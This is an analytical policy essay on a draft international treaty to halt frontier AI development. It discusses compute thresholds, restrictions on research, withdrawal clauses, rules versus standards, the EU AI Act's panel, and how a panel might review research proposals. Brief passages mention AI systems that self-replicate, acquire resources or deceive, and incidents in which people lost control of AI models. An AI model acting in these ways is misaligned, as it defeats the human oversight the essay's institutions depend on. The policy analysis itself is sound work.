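According to the draft, better algorithms reduce the compute needed by about a factor of 3 a year. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall from sixteen chips to fewer than two within two years. If the treaty stops most of the research behind these reductions, the technical body has fewer corrections to make, so how fast it must work depends partly on how well its own restrictions work.

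Unlike many other treaties, one that restricted AI research would partly determine how often it needed to change. The parties to the ozone convention, for example, did not want to slow down atmospheric science and had to respond to its findings as they came. If restrictions on AI research cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3, a tenfold safety margin would last about twice as long. Nobody knows whether the restrictions would achieve that, and the draft gives no estimate.

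There is some reason to think that restrictions would have a large effect. The draft puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 people and suggests that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier models. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. If governments stopped funding and publishing restricted research, and companies could no longer sell the results, many researchers would move to other work even if no inspector visited them.

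The restrictions would be less useful against the dangers that most worry Scher and colleagues, which are sudden jumps in progress and new approaches to AI. Gradual progress gives warning, but progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary compute by a factor of about 7 on its own, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An approach unlike today's might need far less hardware, and a small group with ordinary computers might pursue it without anyone noticing. A ban would make such discoveries rarer by leaving fewer people in the field, but it would be least reliable against small groups, whose success could make every threshold inadequate at once.

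The argument is also slightly circular. Restrictions slow research only if they cover the promising methods, and the technical body has to keep up with research to know which methods are promising. This matters little at the start, when experts who have just left a fast and open field write the first list. It matters more after five or ten years, when the best-informed people might be those breaking the rules.

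That points to a drawback that supporters of the draft should probably take more seriously. A treaty body today could learn about most new methods developed outside the companies by reading papers. The draft forbids parties to publish or teach prohibited research, which would slow the field but also cut off the body's easiest source of information about it. The draft partly makes up for this by requiring each party to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries, and by having inspectors and testers watch supervised runs. But supervised runs use only approved techniques, so inspectors and testers would learn little about new ones from them.

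### Research in secret or outside the agreement

If research continued in secret, the thresholds would look adequate when they no longer were. A hidden team might cut the compute needed for a dangerous model tenfold, while the technical body left the ceiling unchanged because its own tests showed nothing unusual. No voting procedure would help, because nobody would have proposed a change.

The draft proposes many methods for dealing with this problem. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research and track where they work. Auditors would work inside some organisations, such as former AI companies. Whistleblowers would have legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. The two countries would also keep spying on each other, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both.

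Short-notice inspections are a weaker tool than one might expect. They require consensus on the Council, so the United States can block an inspection of an American site and China can block one of a Chinese site. A refusal would look suspicious, but these are the two countries most able to run a secret project, and the system relies largely on intelligence agencies to check them. Those agencies are better at finding large data centres than at finding a dozen people working on an idea.

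In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the earlier version, Scher (2025) admitted that checking a research ban was one of the plan's weak points and compared his list of methods to a kitchen sink. He worried that both powers might hold back some chips before monitoring began and secretly assign some of their best scientists to use them. He added that watching researchers works only while humans do the research. Once AI models do most of it, inspectors have to find out whether anyone is running a capable model on the problem, which he thought much harder. AI models already do a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so this difficulty is closer than it was when he spoke in August 2025.

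States that never join pose a different problem, because the treaty does not bind them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped and nobody restrained the rest, the next country would probably catch up with them in a couple of years. They propose that parties sell no AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders without the technical body's permission, which it would normally refuse. Since very few companies make advanced chips, this would slow most outsiders considerably. If a state went ahead anyway, parties could impose sanctions, and as a last resort the draft treaty authorises sabotage and military strikes on its AI facilities.

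Export controls work well against a rival that needs thousands of chips, but they offer little protection against one that has found a way to manage with fifty. A government that never joined the treaty doesn't have to report such a discovery to the technical body. The claim that restriction slows the target is therefore most convincing while dangerous AI still requires large, visible clusters. During that period, a body that could change its limits in a day and keep them by agreement between two governments would have a fair chance of keeping pace.

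### How such an agreement would end

A body that keeps pace must also judge when to relax its restrictions. The draft has no end date, and its drafters think the halt might need to last for decades. Their report, though not the articles, suggests some conditions for lifting it: a research field with a record of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and perhaps a single cautious project under global monitoring. The Council would decide whether the world had met these conditions, and either member could say that it had not.

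Other treaties offer little guidance on when to end an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined agreements on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

Good criteria for relaxing a treaty's limits are hard to write. A date is easy to check but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies that expect a ban to expire can spend its last year preparing to race. Conditions based on progress in safety are more relevant but easier to dispute. Finke describes one possible test, in which skilled people try to make a model produce harmful output. In one such trial, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding an attack that worked on all ten test cases.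 When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have done so too early.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the question for a limited time. The restrictions would begin immediately and last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. Its proposal would need the parties' approval. If they could not agree on it, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He borrows the idea from the ozone convention, whose parties first committed to research and left specific measures for later. His version differs in imposing the restrictions first and postponing only the conditions for lifting them.

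When governments disagree, the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves the limits in place, while Finke's plan eventually removes them. Finke's version should be easier to sign, because no government has to accept a halt that a rival could prolong indefinitely. But it also lets a government that wants to resume the race do so by rejecting every proposal for five years.

They also differ over early withdrawal. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state's large chip clusters would be removed or made permanently unusable. A state that had left could still be sabotaged or attacked if it then tried to build superintelligence. Finke recommends four months' notice because a country outside the agreement might suddenly obtain enough chips to train at the limit, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a year's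 notice, the parties might still be bound by the agreement when that country caught up.

They disagree mostly about whether countries outside the agreement can get chips. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause entirely if no such country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and Scher and colleagues rely on export controls to bring that about. Requiring long notice before withdrawal is safer if the controls work, but if outsiders get chips anyway, it keeps the states that complied bound by the agreement for longer.

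Neither period would do much to stop a great power that had decided to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and continued its weapons programme under sanctions. They mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China each disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. Without such a measure, neither country seems likely to surrender its data centres when it leaves. If one of the two founders left before any other country had joined the Council, decisions by consensus would require only the remaining government's agreement.

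## Fixed limits or rulings case by case

A treaty body must also decide how much to settle in advance, however few governments have to approve a change. It can publish limits that anyone can look up, or announce a general aim and rule on each project as it arrives. The draft by Scher and colleagues does some of both. It sets a numerical ceiling on training, but its restrictions on research depend on words such as "materially" and "dramatically", which somebody has to interpret.

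### What it costs to write a rule and to apply a standard

Legal scholars call a fixed limit a rule and a general aim a standard. A speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour is a rule, and an instruction to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) worked out when each is the better choice.

In his analysis, rules take more work to write than standards because drafters must find out beforehand which conduct is harmful. Standards take more work to apply because the people they govern have to work out what they require, and officials have to investigate each case afresh. The work of writing a law is done once, but the work of applying it recurs with every case, so rules suit conduct that is common and similar from case to case, and standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

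In an invented example, a treaty body would spend $2 million on experiments and negotiations to settle exactly which savings in compute to restrict, then $5,000 to check each project against those limits. A general ban on dangerous savings would cost only $200,000 to write, but reviewing each project would take $50,000 worth of reviewers' and researchers' time.

| Projects | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
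|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.05 million | $0.7 million |
| 40 | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 400 | $4 million | $20.2 million |

The rule costs $1.8 million more to write and saves $45,000 on each project, so it pays for itself at the fortieth.

That assumes the rule is right as often as the reviewers would be. Suppose each additional mistake costs $100,000 in lost research or harm. If the rule is wrong about one project in twenty, its cost per project rises by $5,000, and the break-even point moves only from 40 projects to 45. But if the projects are so varied that the rule is wrong about half of them, its cost per project rises to $55,000, which is more than the reviewers cost, so the rule wouldn't be worth writing for any number of projects.

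The rule justifies its expense only if the forty projects arrive while it is still correct. If it stays correct for four years, ten projects a year are enough, but if new methods make it obsolete in six months, the projects must arrive at a rate of eighty a year. A fast-moving field therefore favours standards, except where the body can revise a rule cheaply. Replacing one compute threshold with another is fairly cheap once the parties agree, but rewriting a list of dangerous methods means studying the methods again.

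Averages like these are a poor guide if one wrong approval could be catastrophic, because the harm would outweigh every saving in the table. The body should then prefer whichever approach lets through fewer dangerous projects, even if its average results are much worse.

Kaplow was mainly writing about standards whose meaning is settled after people have acted, as when a court decides whether a driver was careless. He expected people to follow rules more closely than standards, because they can more easily learn what a rule requires before they act. A review panel that answers in advance removes much of this advantage. The heart laboratory can ask the panel what "materially" means instead of guessing, but it has to wait for the answer.

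Training runs fit the conditions for a rule well, because there are many of them and inspectors can measure them all in the same unit. Research ideas are more varied, and there may be many of them too. Scher and colleagues put attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. If one attendee in a hundred asked a panel one question a year, the panel would face 700 questions, which would cost $35 million on the figures above. Governments could easily afford that, but they might struggle to find enough reviewers.

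### The case for fixed limits

A company planning a training run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP can tell from the draft treaty that it needs no permission, without consulting a committee whose strictness may change from year to year. If a company breaks a numerical limit, a court can also punish it without much argument about whether it could have known it was doing so. Prosecuting a researcher for having "materially" advanced a field would be much harder, unless a panel had warned the researcher beforehand.

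Fixed limits are also easier for rivals to check. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector who count the operations in a training run should get the same answer. If they have to decide whether a method is a material advance, they may honestly disagree about the same code, and each government may suspect the other of protecting its own companies.

A committee that rules on individual projects is also open to pressure. Each applicant has a lot to gain from a favourable ruling, while the people who would bear the risk probably don't know the committee is meeting. Applicants also know their own work best, so a group that privately hopes to cut compute use by nine tenths has reason to tell the committee it expects to cut it by a third. Companies lobby over fixed limits too, but mostly when governments set or revise them, so opponents have a better chance of noticing.

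A lawyer makes a more demanding case for precision in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. She criticizes proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argues that a ban defined by its outcome cannot take effect until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

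This is a little too strong. A law can act on the likelihood of harm, as when courts convict reckless drivers who have hit nobody. But a court needs to know what made the driving reckless, such as speed or drink, and she argues that a ban on AGI should likewise name what makes an AI system dangerous. Her examples, which she calls merely illustrative, are the ability to replicate without help, to acquire resources on a large scale, and to deceive systematically.

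She also considers the objection that criminal law manages with vague concepts. She replies that a court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a serious wrong, but society survives it, and the threat of prison discourages people from testing the boundary. She expects a ban on AGI to resemble the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which regulators enforce with fines after a product is on the market. Companies would treat the fines as a business expense and work as close to the legal limit as their lawyers allowed, as multinational companies do with tax. By her rough estimate, they get away with about 80 per cent of what they attempt.

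The tax example partly weakens her argument. Tax codes are among the most detailed laws ever written. Precision makes a law easier to enforce against people who break it, but it also lets advisers see exactly how far they can go without breaking it. Several countries have responded by adding a standard, a general provision that lets officials disregard arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax.

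Her best evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where she lists a ban on tests of any yield, "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These numbers are real, but not all of them are prohibitions. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the significant quantities to plan its inspections, and a country may lawfully own far more. The missile figures come from an informal arrangement among exporting countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its parties to make nuclear weapons without ever defining one. It needed no definition because physicists and diplomats already agreed on what a nuclear weapon was. AI researchers have no such agreement about what counts as progress towards superintelligence, so her demand for precision is more reasonable for AI than her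 nuclear examples suggest.

She would rather set limits on capabilities than on compute, which she calls a blunt proxy that policymakers will choose because it is easy to measure. However, nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. A limit on deception might stop a company from selling a dangerous model, but it would give little help to an official deciding whether a university may start an experiment.

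### Europe's number and the panel beside it

The European Union has tried to use a fixed number without relying on it completely. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The European Commission's published text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still has that figure, although legislators had amended other parts by then.

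A model below the threshold can also fall under the extra duties if tests show that it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can consider factors such as the model's size, its training data and how many people use it. This second route matters because the threshold alone misses some strong models. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were near the frontier in 2025 but fall below the threshold.

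By July 2026 the Commission had left the threshold unchanged for about two years, though it had the power to amend it. Even if the compute needed for a given level of ability fell only threefold a year, it would have fallen about ninefold in that time, which is an argument for lowering the threshold. But developers also train with much more compute than they did in 2024, so a threshold meant to pick out only the most advanced models might need to rise. Article 51 requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with "the state of the art", which could support either change. So even a fixed number can leave officials with a judgement to make when they come to revise it.

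A scientific panel of independent experts can press the European Commission to look at a particular model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, who may not work for AI providers. If a simple majority votes to issue an alert, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has two weeks to process it once it is complete. The office can ask for more information before the two weeks begin.

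An alert can concern a specific risk to the Union, or a model that the panel thinks belongs under the extra duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes, but the panel cannot order any of these steps. If the panel wants a company's documents for its own work, a third of its members must back the request, and the AI Office may still refuse.

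Setting up the panel took much longer than two weeks. The Commission adopted the panel's rules in March 2025, closed applications that September and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026. The numerical threshold in Article 51 had by then applied for ten months without a panel in place. The panel has since been fairly active. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of AI models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves AI. It first met in person on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Uuk (2026) reported complaints in October about the pace and resourcing of the wider enforcement effort in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

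An AI treaty could copy this combination of a numerical threshold for ordinary cases and expert judgement for models the threshold misses. But the panel advises on models, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market. Europe therefore has no experience of ruling on research under the Act, and the university group would not need to ask the panel about its experiment.

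### Why lists miss some methods and catch others

Supporters of case-by-case rulings doubt that anyone can write a good list of dangerous research in advance. The annotations to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version of the draft, give an example. Developers today usually describe their work in stages: training a model on a great deal of data, then refining it, then running it. AlphaGo, the program that defeated a champion at the board game Go in 2016, does not fit neatly into those stages, so a list written around them could miss a system like it. A committee writing in 2016 would probably have focused its list on game-playing programs and overlooked the language models that came to matter more.

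Lists can also cover work that has become harmless, or was harmless all along. American arms-export rules classed cryptography as a defence article until 1996, as Scher and colleagues recount, and the government used them to restrict private companies' development and use of it. The listing had made sense when armies and spies were the main users, but it remained after businesses came to need encryption to protect ordinary payments and messages.

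A broadly worded law can last longer. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 forbids unauthorised access to computers without listing the techniques an intruder might use. Parliament has amended it several times, but it still covers kinds of hacking that nobody had thought of in 1990. It works partly because courts can usually tell whether a computer's owner gave permission. Enforcing a ban on dangerous AI research would be harder, because someone would have to judge what other people may one day build with an idea.

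### Two wordings of the same restriction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has tried both approaches to wording. The version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would raise capabilities or efficiency at all. It also restricts every distributed training method and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

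The November 2025 version restricts only research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, or that would undermine verification. It adds the conditions that make the university group's and the company's projects hard to judge (a dramatic saving in compute, and development outside monitored facilities). It also adds the requirement that gains in capability be significant. Both versions use the same words for research into AI chips, restricting any more efficient design.

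The three invented projects show how much the new wording leaves to interpretation.

| Project | Earlier version | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data to save a third of the compute | Restricted, because it improves efficiency | Depends on whether the saving is dramatic |
| Training one model on ordinary computers in several cities | Restricted, because the method is distributed | Depends on what the method would enable others to build |
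| Learning to detect a heart condition from few examples | Depends on whether the method improves those behind frontier models | Depends on whether the method advances general capabilities |

An official could decide two of the three under the earlier version by reading a project description, but all three require a forecast under the later one. Someone has to estimate how well a method will work on models larger than those in the experiment and how people will combine it with other methods, then judge whether the result would be a step towards a machine that nobody has built. The lawyer's objection to defining a ban by its outcome applies at least in part, because although the draft acts before any harm occurs, it defines the prohibited work by where that work might lead.

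The earlier version avoids these forecasts by covering a great deal of harmless work. Read literally, it would restrict a student's attempt to schedule ambulances with hand-written logical rules, because such a program is AI that does not use machine learning. The later version allows the body to restrict other approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, but only if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Most researchers would find this much easier to accept, and it would probably hold back less science.

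Even the broad wording requires judgement. If the student's ambulance program fell under the restriction, officials could still classify it as controlled work and let it go ahead. They would have to decide whether it was dangerous enough to ban, which is much the same question they would face at the start under the later version. American law on nuclear secrets works in a similar way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data about making atomic weapons from the moment anyone produced it, and left a commission to decide what was safe to release.

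The broad wording restricts a new method before anyone has ruled on it, at least by subjecting it to monitoring. Under the narrow wording, a researcher who sincerely thinks a method is a modest improvement can carry on unless an official disagrees. The broad wording is therefore safer when the body is slow, while the narrow wording does less damage to ordinary research. A body that used the narrow wording would need a panel that could answer quickly, or it would learn about some dangerous projects only after they had succeeded.

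### Looking for a test that officials could apply

When Scher and colleagues announced their draft online, a commenter summarised the research provisions as setting up a committee to decide what counts as AGI research, and banning that. He did not object and had no better plan, but he wanted a category that would capture most AGI research, leave other work alone and be politically acceptable. He suggested some tests, which he called bad ideas that might prompt better ones. Researchers might have to declare a specific task, or show by removing parts of a system that it relied on knowledge of one subject. The body might ban a system if it worked well when other researchers copied it into another field, or if testers could make it do certain dangerous things.

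He also warned that a committee could easily go wrong. It would face a lot of pressure to permit more, and it could pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it had not. He asked for examples of institutions that had done a good job of developing unclear policies under strong pressure. One of the draft's authors replied that they did not have good answers about the details of the draft's article on research, and that he would probably make the subject his next big project. The most detailed treaty proposal therefore lacks a settled definition of the research it would ban.

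An official can apply the declared-task test just by reading the application. The hospital passes easily, because detecting one heart condition is about as specific as a task can be. The university group fails, because its method is for a general-purpose language model and the commenter excluded tasks as broad as predicting text. The company with the scattered computers also fails, because its customers could train anything they liked. But the test does not address the worry about the hospital, that its method might work for much more than heart conditions. It is also easy to evade. The university group could declare that it wanted a model to summarise chemistry papers, try its method on that, and publish.

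Trying the hospital's method in another field would be a better test. Reviewers could apply it to a small language model and see whether the model learned from fewer examples. If it did, the method would be restricted, whatever the laboratory's intentions. The university group might pass, though, if its way of choosing data worked on text but failed on images or medical scans. That would be the wrong result, because the most general models learn from text. The test would also restrict many harmless tools, since researchers try to write software and statistical methods that work in more than one field.

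Copying raises another problem, because someone has to try the hospital's method on a general model to find out whether it improves one, and that experiment is itself research the treaty would restrict. If the method works, the reviewers will have made the discovery they were worried about. They could run the test in a secure facility on very small models, but the results may not hold for large models, where accuracy matters most.

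The body could use both tests to choose which projects to review. A project that failed either one would go to a panel, and researchers whose projects passed both could proceed without asking. The tests would probably catch all three projects, but also a lot of harmless work, so they would be a poor basis for a final decision. Once the panel had ruled on enough projects using the same method to be confident of the answer, it could publish a rule and stop reviewing them. On Kaplow's reasoning, it should keep individual rulings for rare and unusual proposals, like the hospital's.

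## How a panel would review a research proposal

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's Research Controls division sets the boundaries between unrestricted and restricted research and between controlled and prohibited work. It answers questions about either boundary from researchers, organisations and governments, and it may change the definitions in response to a request. A question about one project can therefore lead to a new rule for everyone.

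Scher and colleagues compare this work to administering American nuclear secrecy law. A private company can create secret nuclear information by accident, so the National Nuclear Security Administration has to make everyday decisions about exactly what is secret. Under the draft, each country would also have an agency that knew the local researchers and told them what the limits on their research were.

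A right to ask questions helps only people who think to ask. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying a research ban, and two of them would require high-risk organisations and researchers to register their plans with the authorities before starting work and submit their results before publishing them. They count as high-risk if their lawful work resembles prohibited work, or if they have the skill and equipment to do prohibited work well.

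Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidents, but it would also make violations harder to excuse. If a registered group were found doing prohibited research, either officials misjudged its plan or the group did work it never registered, which would be a clear breach.

Between them, the two works settle only some of what a panel would need. The rest has to be inferred.

| Step | What the proposals provide | What they leave open |
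|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Researchers, organisations and governments | Whether anyone can ask about somebody else's project |
| What to disclose | Plans before the work, results before publication | How much detail, and who sees it |
| Sorting | Automated screening, to save time | Which cases need people |
| Who sits | One representative from each party | Any smaller panel of specialists |
| Criteria | The wording of Article VIII | What counts as "dramatically" or "materially" |
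| Deadline and silence | Nothing | Both |
| Effect | The division interprets the boundaries, subject to a Council member's veto | Whether a researcher can rely on the answer |
| Reasons, appeal, expiry | Nothing | All three |

### From a question to a vote

The university group that hopes to train a language model with a third less compute would probably have to register, because improving the training of general-purpose models is about as close as lawful research comes to prohibited work. The heart laboratory might not have to register, but it could still ask for a review. Letting outsiders ask would also be useful, for example when a student is worried about a supervisor's experiment. But a company could use the same right to delay a competitor, so the staff should probably treat outsiders' requests as tips to look into, without opening a case or stopping the work.

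The group could submit all its code and data at the start, as the draft requires for supervised training runs, or only a description. A two-page description would be enough for most projects and would reveal less. It should state the size of the model, the compute, the expected saving and the largest saving the group considers plausible. The last figure matters most. If a group expects a saving of a third but considers nine tenths possible, the panel should worry about the nine tenths. If the panel needed the code, its members could read it at the university. The draft already allows officials to inspect training data on site, with a log of who has seen it.

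Staff would then sort the plans. They could clear the clearly harmless ones, reject the clearly prohibited ones and reuse an earlier answer when someone asked the same question. The university group's plan is neither clearly harmless nor clearly prohibited, so it would go to a panel.

The division would have too many national representatives to rule on a single plan, and most governments would not send a specialist in training methods. A panel of five, drawn from a standing list of experts, seems more practical. A permanent panel would be more consistent, while a panel chosen for each case would know more about the subject. Keeping the same chair and choosing the other four members for each case would give some of both.

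Suppose each panel member has a one-in-five chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a safe one, and the same chance of mistaking a safe one for a dangerous one. If the members err independently, how often the panel is wrong depends on how many votes a project needs for approval.

| Votes needed to approve | Dangerous projects approved | Harmless projects refused |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
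| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

Requiring four votes looks like a fair compromise if a wrong approval does much more damage than a wrong refusal. Real panels would do worse than the table shows, because experts with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.

The panel would also have to decide what "dramatically" means. A saving of a third makes the same compute go 1.5 times as far. At the draft's estimate of ordinary progress, a factor of 3 a year, that gain equals between four and five months of progress. The transformer's gain equaled nearly two years. If the panel drew the line at one year's progress, the university group's gain would be well below it.

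However, three projects that each cut compute use by a third would together make compute go about 3.4 times as far, which is over the threshold. A panel that considered each project alone would approve all three. To prevent this, the panel would have to keep a running total of approved savings and assess how much each new project adds, which would disadvantage whoever applies third. The total would also be uncertain, because two methods that remove the same waste do not save twice as much when combined.

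On these criteria the panel would probably approve the experiment with conditions. The group might have to keep each training run below 10^21 FLOP, stop and report if the saving exceeded one half, and keep its code private until the panel had seen the results. The last condition would annoy many computer scientists, some of whom work in public code repositories from the first day. Scher accepts that researchers in high-risk areas would have to give up working in public.

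### How long an answer should take

Article VIII sets no deadline for answering a researcher. A case from cryptography gives some evidence of how quickly a panel could respond. On 16 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic shared mathematical results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of cryptographers who advise on discoveries that might break encryption. CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) fourteen days later.

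The question was hard. Encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic had found a quantum algorithm for some of these problems. As n, one measure of a problem's size, increases, the algorithm's running time grows far more slowly than anyone had thought possible. But the American standards keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding more components. CIRG calculated that at this size the attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations, which makes it much worse than older attacks that are already impractical. It therefore advised people to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, the American standards agency, published its own statement on 3 December.

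Two weeks is impressive, but CIRG had advantages over a treaty panel. It had finished results to read, whereas the university group has only a plan. Its members were already leading specialists in the subject, and they were giving advice, so nobody could appeal or veto it. CIRG also called its assessment initial and left open whether improved versions of the attack would threaten the standards in practice. On the other hand, CIRG was not yet an established institution when it did this work. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch only on 29 November, the day before the assessment appeared.

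A treaty body could reasonably aim to sort a plan within two days and have a panel rule within fourteen more, with one extension if the panel needed an experiment. The university group would then wait between two and three weeks in an ordinary case. The deadline would have little effect, though, unless there were a consequence for missing it.

If a deadline passes without a decision, the outcome should probably depend on how the proposal was first sorted. A group whose plan looked harmless could start if it heard nothing within two days. A group whose plan had gone to a panel could not start, but if the panel had not ruled by the fifteenth day, the case would pass to the Director-General, who would have five days to decide it personally. If silence always counted as approval, the most difficult proposals would be the most likely to get through, since they take the longest to review, and applicants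 could overload the panel with paperwork and wait. If it always counted as refusal, officials could block a project by ignoring it, and the researchers would have no reasons to argue against.

### What a ruling would be worth

Binding answers from the division seem necessary if researchers are to come forward. If the answers were only advice, a prosecutor who disagreed could still charge the university group two years later. If they bound the authorities, a group that had described its work honestly and kept to the conditions would be safe from punishment. Tax offices in many countries give rulings of this kind. The treaty body cannot provide this protection alone, because each country punishes restricted research under its own statutes and would have to write the protection into its own law.

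Another problem is that the Council members' veto presumably covers a ruling on one experiment, so China could cancel an American university's approval halfway through the work. With a short deadline for vetoes, perhaps a week, the researchers would know when it was safe to start. The effect of vetoing a refusal is less clear, since cancelling a refusal is not quite the same as giving permission.

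If the panel published its reasons, other researchers could work out how it would rule on their own proposals, and readers could see whether it treated American and Chinese laboratories alike. But published reasons can also reveal what the panel wanted to protect. Even if the panel announced only that it had refused a new way of choosing training data, readers could infer that the idea probably worked.

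Secrecy also has drawbacks, as another cryptographic discovery showed in December 2026. American officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption in use, but did not say which encryption was affected. Soghoian argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the lack of solid information caused panic, and that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk. His argument is stronger for encryption than for AI research, because anyone who runs a computer system may need to replace faulty encryption, while hardly anyone outside the university needs to act on its experiment. The panel could publish the type of project, the rough size of the claimed saving, the vote and the outcome, and keep the method in a file that only later panels could open.

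The draft's dispute procedure is only for governments, so a researcher could not use it to appeal a refusal. A second panel with different members could hear such appeals under the same fourteen-day deadline. Appeals against approvals are harder to design. The United States and China already have vetoes, but a country such as France or India would have no way to challenge an approval it thought reckless.

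Rulings should also expire. An approval might last a year, or until the division changed the relevant definition, because a modest method can become powerful when combined with a newer one. Refusals should expire too, so that research does not stay banned only because nobody has recently asked the panel to reconsider it.

If the university group's experiment goes better than planned and saves 60 per cent of the compute, the group has to stop and report. The same compute would go 2.5 times as far, which is about ten months of ordinary progress and just within the limit. But if the panel has already approved a saving of a third elsewhere, the two together come to a factor of 3.75, which is over the limit. The panel would then probably forbid publication and put the method into the secure reporting system that the draft requires each country to set up.

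The group would then have lost its paper by being honest, when it could have tuned the experiment to report a saving of 45 per cent and published. Other groups would notice, so a treaty body that wants truthful reports may have to reward them with money or with confidential credit that universities recognise when they hire. Scher and colleagues mention in another context that governments have controlled dangerous expertise by paying scientists well, and the same approach might work here.

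### Judging work before anyone has done it

Scher admits that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict, and he has good evidence. People who build large models say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefits of several of the most important algorithmic advances varied with scale. So a method that saves 60 per cent on a small model might save 10 per cent or 90 per cent on a large one. Only a large training run, which the treaty forbids, would show how much it saves.

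Supporters of a panel can answer that it need not predict so far ahead, because it can approve a small experiment, look at the result and then decide about the next one. This works well when danger grows with the size of the experiment, but a small experiment is often enough to make the discovery. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A limit of 10^21 FLOP on the university group's training runs would not have stopped most of those advances.

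Approving work in stages is more useful for controlling what happens after a discovery. An official can halt an experiment but cannot take back a paper once people have read it. This suggests that the panel should be fairly lenient when a group registers its plan and stricter when it wants to publish. The panel would still make mistakes, as panels in biology and ocean science have done, but the worst would come at the publication stage, when it had real measurements to examine. It would have to be strict from the start with a company that doesn't intend to publish, because the company can use a method as soon as it has one.

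### Reviewers with something to gain

Most of the people who best understand frontier training methods work, or recently worked, for a handful of companies. A reviewer from the applicant's company has an obvious reason to approve the proposal, while one from a competitor may want to reject it or to learn about the applicant's research by reading it.

CIRG gives some idea of how a field copes with this. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity. Most are university professors, and four list a tie to a company such as IBM or the investment firm a16z. None lists a tie to Anthropic or OpenAI, so the group could judge Anthropic's results with some independence. But experts can also have interests that aren't financial. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design the standards that the new attack targeted. Excluding him would have removed an obvious conflict of interest, but the group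 would have lost one of the people who knew most about the subject.

Finding independent reviewers would be harder in AI than in cryptography, where much of the leading work still happens in universities. The European Union bars employees of AI providers from its scientific panel, and a treaty body could do the same. It would lose some knowledge, but it could ask company researchers to give evidence and answer questions without voting. If the treaty made companies stop frontier research, many of their best people would be looking for work, and some would make excellent reviewers once they had sold their shares.

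Reviewers' nationalities could also bias their judgment. An American expert might judge a Chinese laboratory's proposal harshly, or suspect Chinese colleagues of being lenient with it. The panel could hide the applicant's name, but in a small field the reviewers would often guess it. Requiring four votes out of five helps somewhat, because no single government's expert can push a project through or block it.

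### Keeping a dangerous idea from spreading

People have to learn an idea to review it. Under the draft, many people might learn the university group's method, because the technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments. A company that asked whether its new method was allowed would be giving it to the two states most able to use it in secret.

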